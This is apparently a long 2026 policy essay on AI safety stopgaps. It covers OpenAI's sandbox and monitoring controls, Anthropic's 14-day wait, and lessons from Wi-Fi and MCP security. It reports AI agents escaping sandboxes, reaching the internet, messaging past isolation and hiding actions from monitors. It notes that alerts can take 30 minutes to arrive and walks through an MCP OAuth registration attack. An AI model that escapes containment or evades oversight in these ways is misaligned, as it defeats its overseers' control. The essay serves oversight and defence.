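ASL-3 and OpenAI's "High" safeguards were mostly designed to stop customers from misusing a finished model. The incidents of 2026 happened inside the companies, during testing and training. In July, while trying to complete a task, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

OpenAI paused some of the work in which its models could run code or reach the internet. It then introduced controls including sandboxes (closed environments meant to contain whatever runs inside them), network isolation and continuous security testing, according to Infosecurity Magazine. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. In this kind of training, a model tries tasks and learns from its scores, which gives it many chances to find shortcuts its developers did not intend. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI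 Training* (Heath, 2026) also reported that the company had moved resources towards safety.

In the new monitoring system, classifiers flag suspicious activity for automated investigators, which examine the agent's tool use, actions and written reasoning. The written reasoning is useful evidence only as long as it reflects what the model is doing. OpenAI designed the system to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. An agent that takes one action every five seconds would take 360 actions in that time, on top of any it took before detection. That may be fast enough to catch an agent slowly exploring a network, but it is too slow to prevent a short attack, so the sandboxes and network isolation have to do that.

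In September, about a month after OpenAI described these controls, one of them failed when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments.

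According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents got out of their sandboxes by exploiting badly configured services and unknown flaws in open-source software. They could then spread to other systems and get online. They also sent messages past barriers meant to isolate them. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses, cut off internet access and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

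One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Its developers had fixed the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version, so users stayed exposed.

In its account of the exercise, OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that take some effort, or routes that the monitors would notice only after an agent had used them. Finding many flaws in one short exercise is a good reason to hold such exercises, but it also suggests that more flaws remain.

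On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI safety, published the results of a pilot review. They had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs. By then OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

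The September pause worked as a stopgap should, because it stopped the riskiest work while engineers prepared stronger protection and ended when that protection was in use. Its weakness was that OpenAI decided when the protection was strong enough. Outside reviewers could have checked the repairs before training resumed, though this would have lengthened the pause.

### Limiting who could use Astra

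OpenAI used separate safeguards for internal work on GPT-6 Astra and for customers' access to it. On 7 August, OpenAI paused internal work on the model until stricter security controls were in place, after tests suggested that Astra might reach "Critical", the top level for cyber capability in the company's safety framework. The work was still paused on 18 August. In early September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical and began to release it, but gave only a small group of testers access to its full cyber capabilities. The version for other customers refuses advanced cyber requests.

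This restriction resembles Meta's Rule of Two, which limits what agents may do. It depends less on judging each request correctly, because most users have no approved way to reach the most dangerous features. However, ordinary users still use the same underlying model, guarded by refusals, so a jailbreak could expose some of what the restriction is meant to withhold. OpenAI intends to widen access and loosen the cyber safeguards later, and could do so too early.

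Limits on customers also did not prevent the September incident, which involved a research model inside OpenAI. A company can have strong safeguards on the product it sells but weak ones on the model it is training, which is often more capable.

### Fourteen days

Anthropic's measures of 30 November 2026 address the same internal use, particularly the use of new models to build better ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced them in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), along with proposals for legislation.

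AI companies already use their models to write code and prepare training data. In the extreme form of this process, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, a model would build its successor without human help or understanding, and that successor would build the next. Amodei thinks AI may soon be capable of this and that it would be dangerous for any company to do it. He proposes a law requiring companies to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. The wait would initially be about 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it.

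Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier of capabilities. Staff may still use the new model for safety and security work, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes Amodei describing the wait as a "first small step" and an experiment.

This is unusually clear for an admitted stopgap, because Amodei says the measure is small, names the stronger version and gives a number for each. Nothing technical prevents Anthropic from waiting 60 days, but its competitors might not wait, so the stronger version depends on a law that applies to all the companies.

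The effect of either wait depends on how much better the new model is at this research. While it waits, Anthropic can keep using the previous model. Let *w* be the length of the wait in days, and let *g* be how many times faster capabilities research goes with the new model than with the old one. Work that takes *w* days with the old model would take *w*/*g* days with the new one, so the wait delays progress by:

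*d* = *w*(1 − 1/*g*)

The values of *g* below are invented for illustration.

| Research speed with the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from 60 days | Delay from 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% faster | 1.3 days | 5.5 days | 8.2 days |
| 20% faster | 2.3 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. That figure covers all the AI help Anthropic's researchers receive, so the speedup from replacing one model with the next is probably smaller. On these assumptions, a 14-day wait delays each generation by a few days.

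The same calculation weakens the competitive argument against a longer wait. If a new model speeds up research by 20%, waiting 60 days sets Anthropic's research back by only about 10 days. If the new model doubles the speed of research, the delay is much longer, but the case for slowing down is also stronger.

The wait may be more useful for other reasons, such as giving safety staff two weeks to study a model before it affects the next one. Amodei argues that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately. Anthropic will also learn whether it can enforce the rule, which requires someone to decide which tasks count as capabilities research in a company where most staff use AI for coding.

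### The larger delays

Anthropic's other steps are likely to have more effect. It postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay of at least six weeks, and that Anthropic would extend it if not satisfied with its progress by January. Dozens of technical staff had already moved from capabilities work to safety and security, and more than 100 others were following. The company said it had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

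Anthropic has also stopped the general release of new frontier models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the pause is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development. Parekh says it will last until the company's misuse classifiers improve. Classifiers allowed Anthropic to release a model in 2025 whose danger it could not measure, but by late 2026 it no longer thought they were good enough for the next one.

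The pause has not been tested for long. The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) notes that Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had kept releasing frontier models since calling for a slower pace in September. The cost to Anthropic will depend on how long it withholds a model that is ready for sale.

Amodei gives three reasons for slowing down instead of stopping. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from the technology, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also hopes that other companies will copy its practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them,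 and says those companies then become more interested in those practices.

Some evidence supports this theory. In September, Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. In October, it agreed to an assessment by METR, which published findings in November. Amodei notes that a White House accord with AI companies has since recommended similar steps. He also acknowledges a tension in the strategy, because a leading company has more influence over the others but also speeds up the field.

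### Critics of a slower pace

Häggström, who thinks Anthropic should abandon the attempt to build such systems, calculates that if AI goes beyond human control after six more generations of Claude, six waits of 14 days would postpone this by 84 days. He calls this estimate generous to Anthropic because it assumes no progress during each wait. The formula above also gives a shorter delay, only 14 days in total if each new model speeds up research by 20%.

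He also rejects the argument from competition. In his view, a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do. His conclusion follows if one shares his estimate of the risk and thinks rivals would not take Anthropic's place. Amodei disagrees on both points. He thinks careful development can make the risks very small, and that Anthropic makes other companies safer by being among the leading developers.

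Other critics say even the full proposal is too weak. Common Dreams (2026) quotes Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, who said the waiting periods were too short and that nothing in the proposals would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until comprehensive federal rules were in place.

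Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, object to case-by-case approval itself. They argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so approval would let companies continue much as before with an official endorsement. This extends the worry about false assurance from users to governments and the public. Amodei reduced that risk by describing the 14-day wait as small. An official approval would be harder to qualify, because most people who hear that a regulator has approved a model will not read the conditions.

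OpenAI published its own proposals on the same day. Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, called for limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence and for developers to prove that their safeguards are sufficient before crossing each capability threshold. Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) explains that the thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and that the conditions for the first would focus on how well people can monitor the model.

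Altman and Brockman said that the September pause put their company at a real competitive disadvantage, and that they found such decisions hard to make without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that they want common standards so that cautious companies are not at a disadvantage. Both companies are therefore asking for rules that would let them keep their stricter measures without falling behind. They would obviously benefit from rules that also bind their competitors, but the problem they describe is real. The same problem held back DNSSEC, because each operator gained little from acting alone.

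### From a pledge to pause to a promise to wait

Nine months earlier, Anthropic had dropped a much stronger commitment, its promise to pause if its protections fell behind its models' capabilities. Semafor describes the old rule as a binary trigger, which the February 2026 rewrite replaced with more flexible responses. The new policy still provides for delay, but only while Anthropic has a significant lead over its competitors.

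Anthropic's reasons were partly about competition. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member preferred flexibility to binding commitments. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation. Anthropic also said that danger was difficult to measure. A rule that depends on a clear threshold is hard to apply when test results are unclear. Karnofsky's account of the pressure to conclude that a model was below the threshold supports this concern.

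The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The waiting period is divided the same way, with 14 days for Anthropic and 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. This division is more honest than making a promise and abandoning it when it becomes hard to keep. But it also makes it easier for a company to keep its own commitments weak while supporting stronger ones that it doesn't have to follow.

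Two AI companies have slowed down since February, which complicates the argument that a single company cannot. Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks on its own initiative, and OpenAI stopped training its best models for 11 days after an incident. Parekh reports Amodei's view that six weeks is a lot when American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. A company can slow down alone for weeks, but none has yet shown that it would do so for many months.

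Some interim commitments have grown stronger and others weaker, and the direction seems to depend on what they require. Anthropic's classifiers became cheaper to run and harder to defeat, and OpenAI tightened its controls after July and again after September. These improvements protect a company's products and systems while letting it keep working. Commitments that could force a company to stop have weakened. In May 2025, about a week before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude some sophisticated insiders, so it no longer had to defend against them to release the model. It dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026. Two companies over two years are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits companies' incentive to keep working.

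Amodei said Anthropic may add days to the waiting period over time, but gave no dates or conditions. Any increase will therefore depend on the judgement of a company that is now publicly traded. Before it went public in November, Anthropic repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests.

The stronger version depends on Congress, where Anthropic has influence. Charlie Bullock, of the policy organisation LawAI, agreed with many of Amodei's proposals but said the only federal bill Anthropic had supported would do none of what his essay describes. That bill, an industry draft from October, would override some state AI laws and limit the government's power to block dangerous models. Amodei has promised to make his proposals one of his top priorities as chief executive. Bullock suggested turning the essay into a strong federal bill and asking Anthropic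 to say publicly whether it supports the bill.

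## Which lessons from security engineering carry over to AI systems?

Anthropic announced its 14-day wait without setting a date or condition for lengthening it, and manufacturers began selling equipment with TKIP in 2003 without setting a date for removing it. Security engineers have since learned a lot about how to phase out weak practices, but mostly from equipment that behaves very differently from an AI system. Six differences determine how much of that experience applies.

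| Question | Wi-Fi in 2002 | AI systems in 2026 | Effect on the case for an AI stopgap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does anyone know the successor? | Yes, the AES-based protocol | For agents with narrow jobs, but not for general assistants | Weaker for general assistants |
| Can engineers calculate its strength? | Yes, against known attacks | No, they can only test it | Weaker |
| Were people exposed before the safeguard existed? | Yes, on more than 15 million devices | Yes for tools and models already in use, usually not for a new model | Stronger for what is in use, weaker for a new model |
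| How fast do attackers adapt? | About six years to the first practical attack | Hours to months | Weaker |
| Who can update deployed systems? | Each owner | The developer of a hosted model, but nobody for every copy of released weights | Stronger for hosted models, weaker for released weights |
| Who bears the harm? | Mostly the network's owner and users | Often people who never chose the system | Weaker |

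Free certificates and browser warnings moved websites to HTTPS because HTTPS already existed. Bucknall and colleagues point out that such measures can spread a secure protocol only after someone has defined it, and that many weaknesses of AI agents have no robust technical solution yet. Developers of narrow agents can apply the lesson by adopting existing designs like CaMeL, but developers of general assistants have no comparable secure design to move their users to.

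The second difference is smaller than it looks. Ferguson's estimate for Michael covered only attackers who guess the tag, and Beck and Tews later recovered the tag by other means. AI developers have no such estimate for a classifier, only a record of how long their testers needed to get past it. That record goes out of date when the model changes, and developers update AI models every few months, which can remove old weaknesses or add new ones. Bucknall and colleagues contrast this with people, whose susceptibility to scams stays much the same from year to year.

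Attackers of AI systems can also share what they learn more easily than attackers of Wi-Fi could. Someone attacking TKIP had to be within radio range of the network, whereas anyone can copy the text of a jailbreak. An AI stopgap is therefore likely to fail sooner than TKIP did, and it needs someone who can replace it quickly.

When a developer hosts its own model, it can repair a safeguard for every customer at once, whereas Wi-Fi owners had to install updates themselves. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. This central control is the best argument for an AI stopgap, because the developer can replace a weak filter with a better one within a day.

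That argument fails once a developer publishes a model's weights, since anyone with a copy can cheaply remove the safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training with ten examples for less than $0.20. GPT-3.5 Turbo is a hosted model, and the researchers used a service that lets customers train it further, so hosting alone does not prevent the attack. However, OpenAI could stop offering that service, while a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

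Gomes argues that restricting access to weights may push people towards less visible channels. He cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The survey is evidence that people get around bans at work, but it does not show that they would cause more harm if developers withheld weights.

He also reports that by 2025 the Hugging Face platform hosted more than two million public models. Because people already have those models, a partial protection against their misuse, such as a better fraud check at a bank, is justified for the same reason as TKIP was for old Wi-Fi cards. By contrast, a developer that releases a new, more capable model creates the exposure itself.

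Some of that exposure falls on strangers. The owner of a Wi-Fi network who chose TKIP mostly risked their own and their users' data, but Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026, had no part in the decision to run them. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the AI commentator thezvi quotes Sean Heelan, a security researcher, who thinks OpenAI treats its training as something that must go ahead while it tries to minimise incidents. Heelan believes outsiders expect a guarantee that training will not interfere with other businesses. thezvi would accept some damage if OpenAI could and did pay for all of it, but not unlimited damage. A company that doesn't pay for the harm has less reason to notice that its stopgap is failing.

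### The Model Context Protocol

The connections between agents and their tools resemble Wi-Fi more closely than the models do. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a common format for those connections. A small program called an MCP server gives agents tools for tasks such as searching a database or sending an email. According to Bucknall and colleagues, one researcher had identified more than 70,000 potential servers by February 2026, about 15 months after the launch. The early internet took roughly two decades to reach a similar number of computers.

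MCP is a fairer test of the Wi-Fi lessons than a jailbreak filter, because its servers have many owners and nobody can update them all at once, and because its designers know how to build better versions of some parts.

The first version of MCP did not require remote servers to check who was connecting, because its designers saw it mainly as a way to link programs on one computer. In March 2025 they added optional authorisation through OAuth, an existing standard that lets people give a program access to an account without sharing their password. A program must first register with the server. There are too many agent programs for server operators to register each one by hand, so the designers recommended Dynamic Client Registration (DCR), which lets a program register itself.

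Self-registration is convenient for attackers too. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, describe the main attack:

1. The attacker registers a program with the server and names a web address under the attacker's control as the place to send login codes. The server accepts this and issues a genuine ID.
2. The attacker sends the victim a link to the server's real login page with that ID in it.
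3. The victim logs in and approves the request, and the server sends the code to the attacker's address.
4. The attacker exchanges the code for a token that gives access to whatever the victim has connected, which may include email or payment accounts.

Some servers make the deception easier by accepting IDs that nobody registered, which lets the attacker use the name of a program the victim trusts.

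Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers and found registration flaws of this kind in 115 (96.6%). Every server had at least one flaw. They checked each of their tool's 379 alerts by hand and kept 325. They did not carry any attack through to real users' data, so they showed that the servers were vulnerable but not how often criminals had exploited them.

The percentage does not apply to MCP servers in general. Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live remote servers, of which 2,428 used OAuth and 1,118 advertised DCR. The 119 servers they tested were about 5% of those using OAuth, and all had DCR because the tests required it. They also had to leave out 316 servers behind strict company access controls, whose operators may have been more careful about registration too.

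In November 2025 the designers of MCP made Client ID Metadata Documents (CIMD) their first choice over Dynamic Client Registration (DCR). With CIMD, a program identifies itself by a web address that holds its details, so the server can see who controls that address. Bucknall and colleagues report that the developers of many servers had lacked the expertise to implement DCR correctly. The designers kept DCR as a fallback so that older programs would still work.

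DCR now serves as a fallback, as TKIP does in a mixed-mode network, although nobody released it as a weak or temporary measure. Its effect may be worse than TKIP's. Mixed mode still protects most of a newer device's traffic, but an MCP server that accepts both DCR and CIMD leaves the old registration page open to everyone, including an attacker who doesn't need CIMD. The server's users gain little protection against the attack above until the operator closes that page or checks who is registering.

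The official MCP registry, a public catalogue of servers, comes closer to the definition of an admitted stopgap. Its makers launched it with community moderation and left scanning servers' code for a later version. Bucknall and colleagues mention an unofficial server for the email service Postmark that had 15 harmless versions before it began secretly copying users' emails to an outsider. Scanning code only when a server first joins the catalogue would miss that kind of attack, so the later version of the registry would have to scan every update.

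### The dispute over local servers

Many MCP servers still run on the user's computer, where the agent program starts them by running a command from its configuration file. In April 2026 the security company OX Security disclosed that MCP's official software development kits, the ready-made code that most developers build on, pass this command to the operating system without checking it. Anyone who can alter the file can therefore run any program on the computer.

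One proposed fix would let agent programs start only verified servers, each described in a published manifest. Anthropic replied that this was not a vulnerability in MCP. MCP's design assumes that users can trust their configuration files, and the developer of each agent program has to protect them. Anthropic later updated MCP's security policy to make this clear.

Anthropic's position is reasonable for a file that only the computer's owner can change, because someone who can edit it has often broken into the computer already. It is less convincing for agents, which are meant to edit files and install tools for a user, sometimes after reading text from strangers. Dividing responsibility this way also relies on thousands of developers to write a check that a few maintainers could have written once.

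Compatibility was also part of the problem. Bucknall and colleagues note that the repair would have broken the way every existing local server starts. Server developers would have had to publish manifests, and the makers of agent programs would have had to enforce them. The maintainers could have limited the disruption by requiring manifests for new servers first, as the payment-card industry did when it banned new WEP systems before old ones. Even this approach takes more work the longer it is delayed, because every unverified server published in the meantime must also be converted.

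### Does MCP already have a security deficit?

Bucknall and colleagues warn that MCP could build up a security deficit, meaning weaknesses that become harder to repair as more people adopt the protocol. They argue that the conditions for a deficit are present, but say they have not shown that one exists, and they ask for measurements.

The study by Zhou and colleagues is the best measurement available, and it answers part of the question. They found that serious flaws were common in the servers they could test, and that 40.55% of the live remote servers had no authentication. In a random sample of those unauthenticated servers, most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data, but one was a company's customer database that let anyone read more than 5,000 records.

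But finding many flaws at one moment is not enough to show a deficit in this sense, because they might be the ordinary mistakes of a young protocol and could disappear as developers update their kits. Telling the difference would require scanning the same servers repeatedly and recording how many still accept DCR and how many clients still need it. The warning would look exaggerated if flaws fell quickly while adoption grew, whereas a steady share of open registration pages two years after CIMD's introduction would support it.

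### Building a stopgap that ends

The maintainers of MCP could have set an end date for DCR when they introduced CIMD. An end date is suitable when the successor is ready and people mainly need time to install it. If nobody knows what the successor will be, the makers can instead set a review date and say which result would make them withdraw the stopgap.

A stopgap's end date may matter less than what happens if nobody acts by then. When the Wi-Fi Alliance's deadline for ending mixed mode passed in 2014, manufacturers could carry on as before. Under OpenAI's monitoring rules of August 2026, by contrast, staff must pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI also kept many research workloads paused until it had moved them to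 environments that met its new standard. Permission to rely on a stopgap could similarly lapse on its end date unless the stopgap's owner renews it with new evidence.

A simple calculation shows why the default makes a difference. Suppose a stopgap comes up for review once a year and survives each review with probability *q*, independently of earlier ones. The average number of reviews it survives is:

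*q*/(1 − *q*)

Suppose a stopgap has probability *q* of surviving each review. If someone has to act to remove it, *q* might be 90%, and it would survive nine reviews on average. If it ends unless someone justifies keeping it, *q* might be 50%, and it would survive one on average. These probabilities are invented, but when a stopgap would otherwise last through many reviews, even a modest drop in *q* shortens its life considerably.

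Reviewers also need to know who still depends on the old method. Researchers counted TKIP networks by walking around cities, because nobody had a central record. MCP server operators could count how many clients register through DCR, and the developer of a hosted model can count every request that its filter handles. Publishing those numbers lets others judge a claim that removing the old method would cut off too many people. The same report should include failures, including successful attacks by outside testers who were free to adapt their methods. Users who see a filter's failure rate next to its name are less likely to overestimate the filter.

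Defaults determine how much work remains when a stopgap reaches its end date. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that MCP's official development kits could warn users when an agent connects to an uncertified server, and that someone could provide free automatic scanning. They also suggest that governments and large companies could require certification for critical servers. A warning is easy to introduce, but people who see it every day will learn to click past it. Refusing the connection unless the user changes a setting would protect more people but also annoy more. Either default would reach only people who install the new kit.

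Refusing to fall back to the old method matters most where an attacker can choose the method. As long as a server accepts Dynamic Client Registration (DCR) from anyone, adding Client ID Metadata Documents (CIMD) does little to stop a malicious registration. Operators could keep DCR for a short list of known older clients and reject everyone else. This would still cut off some legitimate users, so operators need to know how many rely on DCR before setting a date for the change.

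A stopgap also needs a named person or body responsible for its successor, with a budget for the work, and someone must be able to replace them if they do nothing. The obvious candidates for MCP are its two lead maintainers, who Bucknall and colleagues explain hold their posts for life and have ultimate authority over the protocol. MCP belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation, whose board has representatives from eight companies and one more for a lower tier of members. The maintainers could set a deadline for DCR more easily than the Wi-Fi industry could for TKIP. But they could also block a security measure that their employers disliked, and the community has no way to remove them. At the Internet Engineering Task Force, by contrast, a committee of ten randomly chosen contributors appoints most of the leaders, and a similar committee can remove them.

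### Safety cases with triggers

These commitments need to be written down somewhere people will check before and after a release, such as in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of the most capable AI systems should likewise be able to explain why they think those systems are safe enough.

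A safety case breaks a broad claim into smaller ones that people can test. In Clymer and colleagues' example, a hosted assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The top claim is that, with safeguards, the assistant does not raise the expected harm above a chosen threshold. Supporting claims are that the red team (the people hired to defeat the safeguards) is at least as capable as real novices, and that the developer will correct a dangerous deployment within one month.

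The developer estimates expected annual harm as:

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *f*(*t*) describes how much time novices are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after time *t*. The developer calculates *R* with and without the assistant, and the difference is the risk that the assistant adds.

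Safeguards reduce *R* by making each stage of an attempt take longer. If a novice needs *r* requests and makes *Q* a day, the work takes *r*/*Q* days on an unprotected model. Safeguards add *E*(*r*), the time needed to evade them, which the developer estimates from the red team's results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plan needs 120 requests at two a day, and evading the safeguards takes an extra quarter of a day per request. The plan then takes 90 days instead of 60. If 20 of every 100 novices would persist for 60 days but only 5 would persist for 90, the safeguards cut the number who complete the requests by three quarters.

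Testing continues after release, because somebody may publish a universal jailbreak that brings *E*(*r*) close to zero. When Clymer and colleagues simulated this, risk took three months to rise above the threshold, since novices still needed time to carry out their plans. A one-month reaction time would be short enough in that case, provided the developer acted when its forecast for the coming month reached the threshold. It would first try to improve the safeguards and, if that failed, restrict access to the assistant.

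A safety case is therefore a natural place to set the conditions for ending a stopgap. The developer may keep the assistant available only while certain claims remain true, and each claim can have a trigger attached. If the red team stops work, for example, the developer no longer has evidence for *E*(*r*), and the case for continued release lapses. If the developer had released the weights, it could not honestly make the one-month claim, because it could not restrict access to copies that other people hold.

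The figures in the example are much less certain than its structure. Clymer and colleagues call one month an arbitrary placeholder and describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They say a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such fast threats as an open problem. Very cautious assumptions would not solve the problem, because a developer that keeps getting false alarms may start to ignore them.

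The claim that the safeguards will stay in place looks weakest. It rests mainly on the developer's own procedural commitments and the judgement that no outsider is likely to remove the safeguards. Anthropic narrowed its security standard shortly before activating ASL-3, which shows that a developer can change such commitments when they become inconvenient. A stronger safety case would require the developer to announce any weakening in advance and would treat it as a reason to repeat the whole review.

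### OpenAI's version

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the internal or external deployment of a finished model. Clymer and colleagues instead covered deployment but not training.

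Several of the guidelines set conditions for stopping work. OpenAI recommends measuring whether a model recognises that someone is testing it, and setting a level at which further work must stop. A priority alert should reach a person on call and automatically pause the affected training run. Records of agents' actions should go into storage that nobody can alter, so that investigators can trust them.

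According to thezvi, other guidelines assign responsibility by having staff write down their objections before a run begins and by requiring approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. They also call for the ability to roll a model back, investigations after incidents and public disclosure. thezvi thought that doing all this would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He wanted attempted misbehaviour to count as an incident even when a safeguard stopped it. This would help with review triggers, because blocked attempts can reveal that a model has become more dangerous while the safeguards still work.

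OpenAI has since extended the approach. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, it said it had introduced a safety case process and now required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to customers. It also said it trains its frontier models without live internet access because of the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. Outsiders can tell from this what would have to improve before OpenAI lifted the restriction, but not by how much.

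OpenAI's reaction times are far shorter than a month. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, reports that a central control can stop further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of an order. But the alert can take up to 30 minutes and ruling out a false alarm another 30, so a harmful activity could continue for about an hour after the first sign of trouble. A faster control would barely shorten that time. Pausing the activity as soon as the alert arrives would shorten it more, although false alarms would then interrupt more research.

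Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed for the model activity it covers. A company has an incentive to remove such an expensive safeguard as soon as it can, so the conditions for ending it need as much scrutiny as the conditions for keeping an inexpensive one.

### Untested claims

Outsiders have only begun to examine OpenAI's arguments. On 16 November 2026, the company signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will place a team of six inside the company for four months. The team will test four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting safeguards and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour.

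Apollo will publish two reports that state their limitations. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. thezvi praised the choice of assessors but thought their access was narrower than the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. The reports will show whether outsiders can check a safety case under these conditions, but finding out whether safety cases reduce harm would require comparing models released with one to similar models released without one.

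There is no clear example yet of an AI company ending a safeguard, or withdrawing a product that relied on one, because of a date or threshold it had published in advance. Developers' reaction times would be easier to test. Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers practise their response before deployment. A developer could give its staff a simulated universal jailbreak without warning and measure how long they take to notice it, agree on a response and restrict access. If the whole process took six weeks, the one-month claim would be false, and the developer would have to shorten its response or withhold the model.
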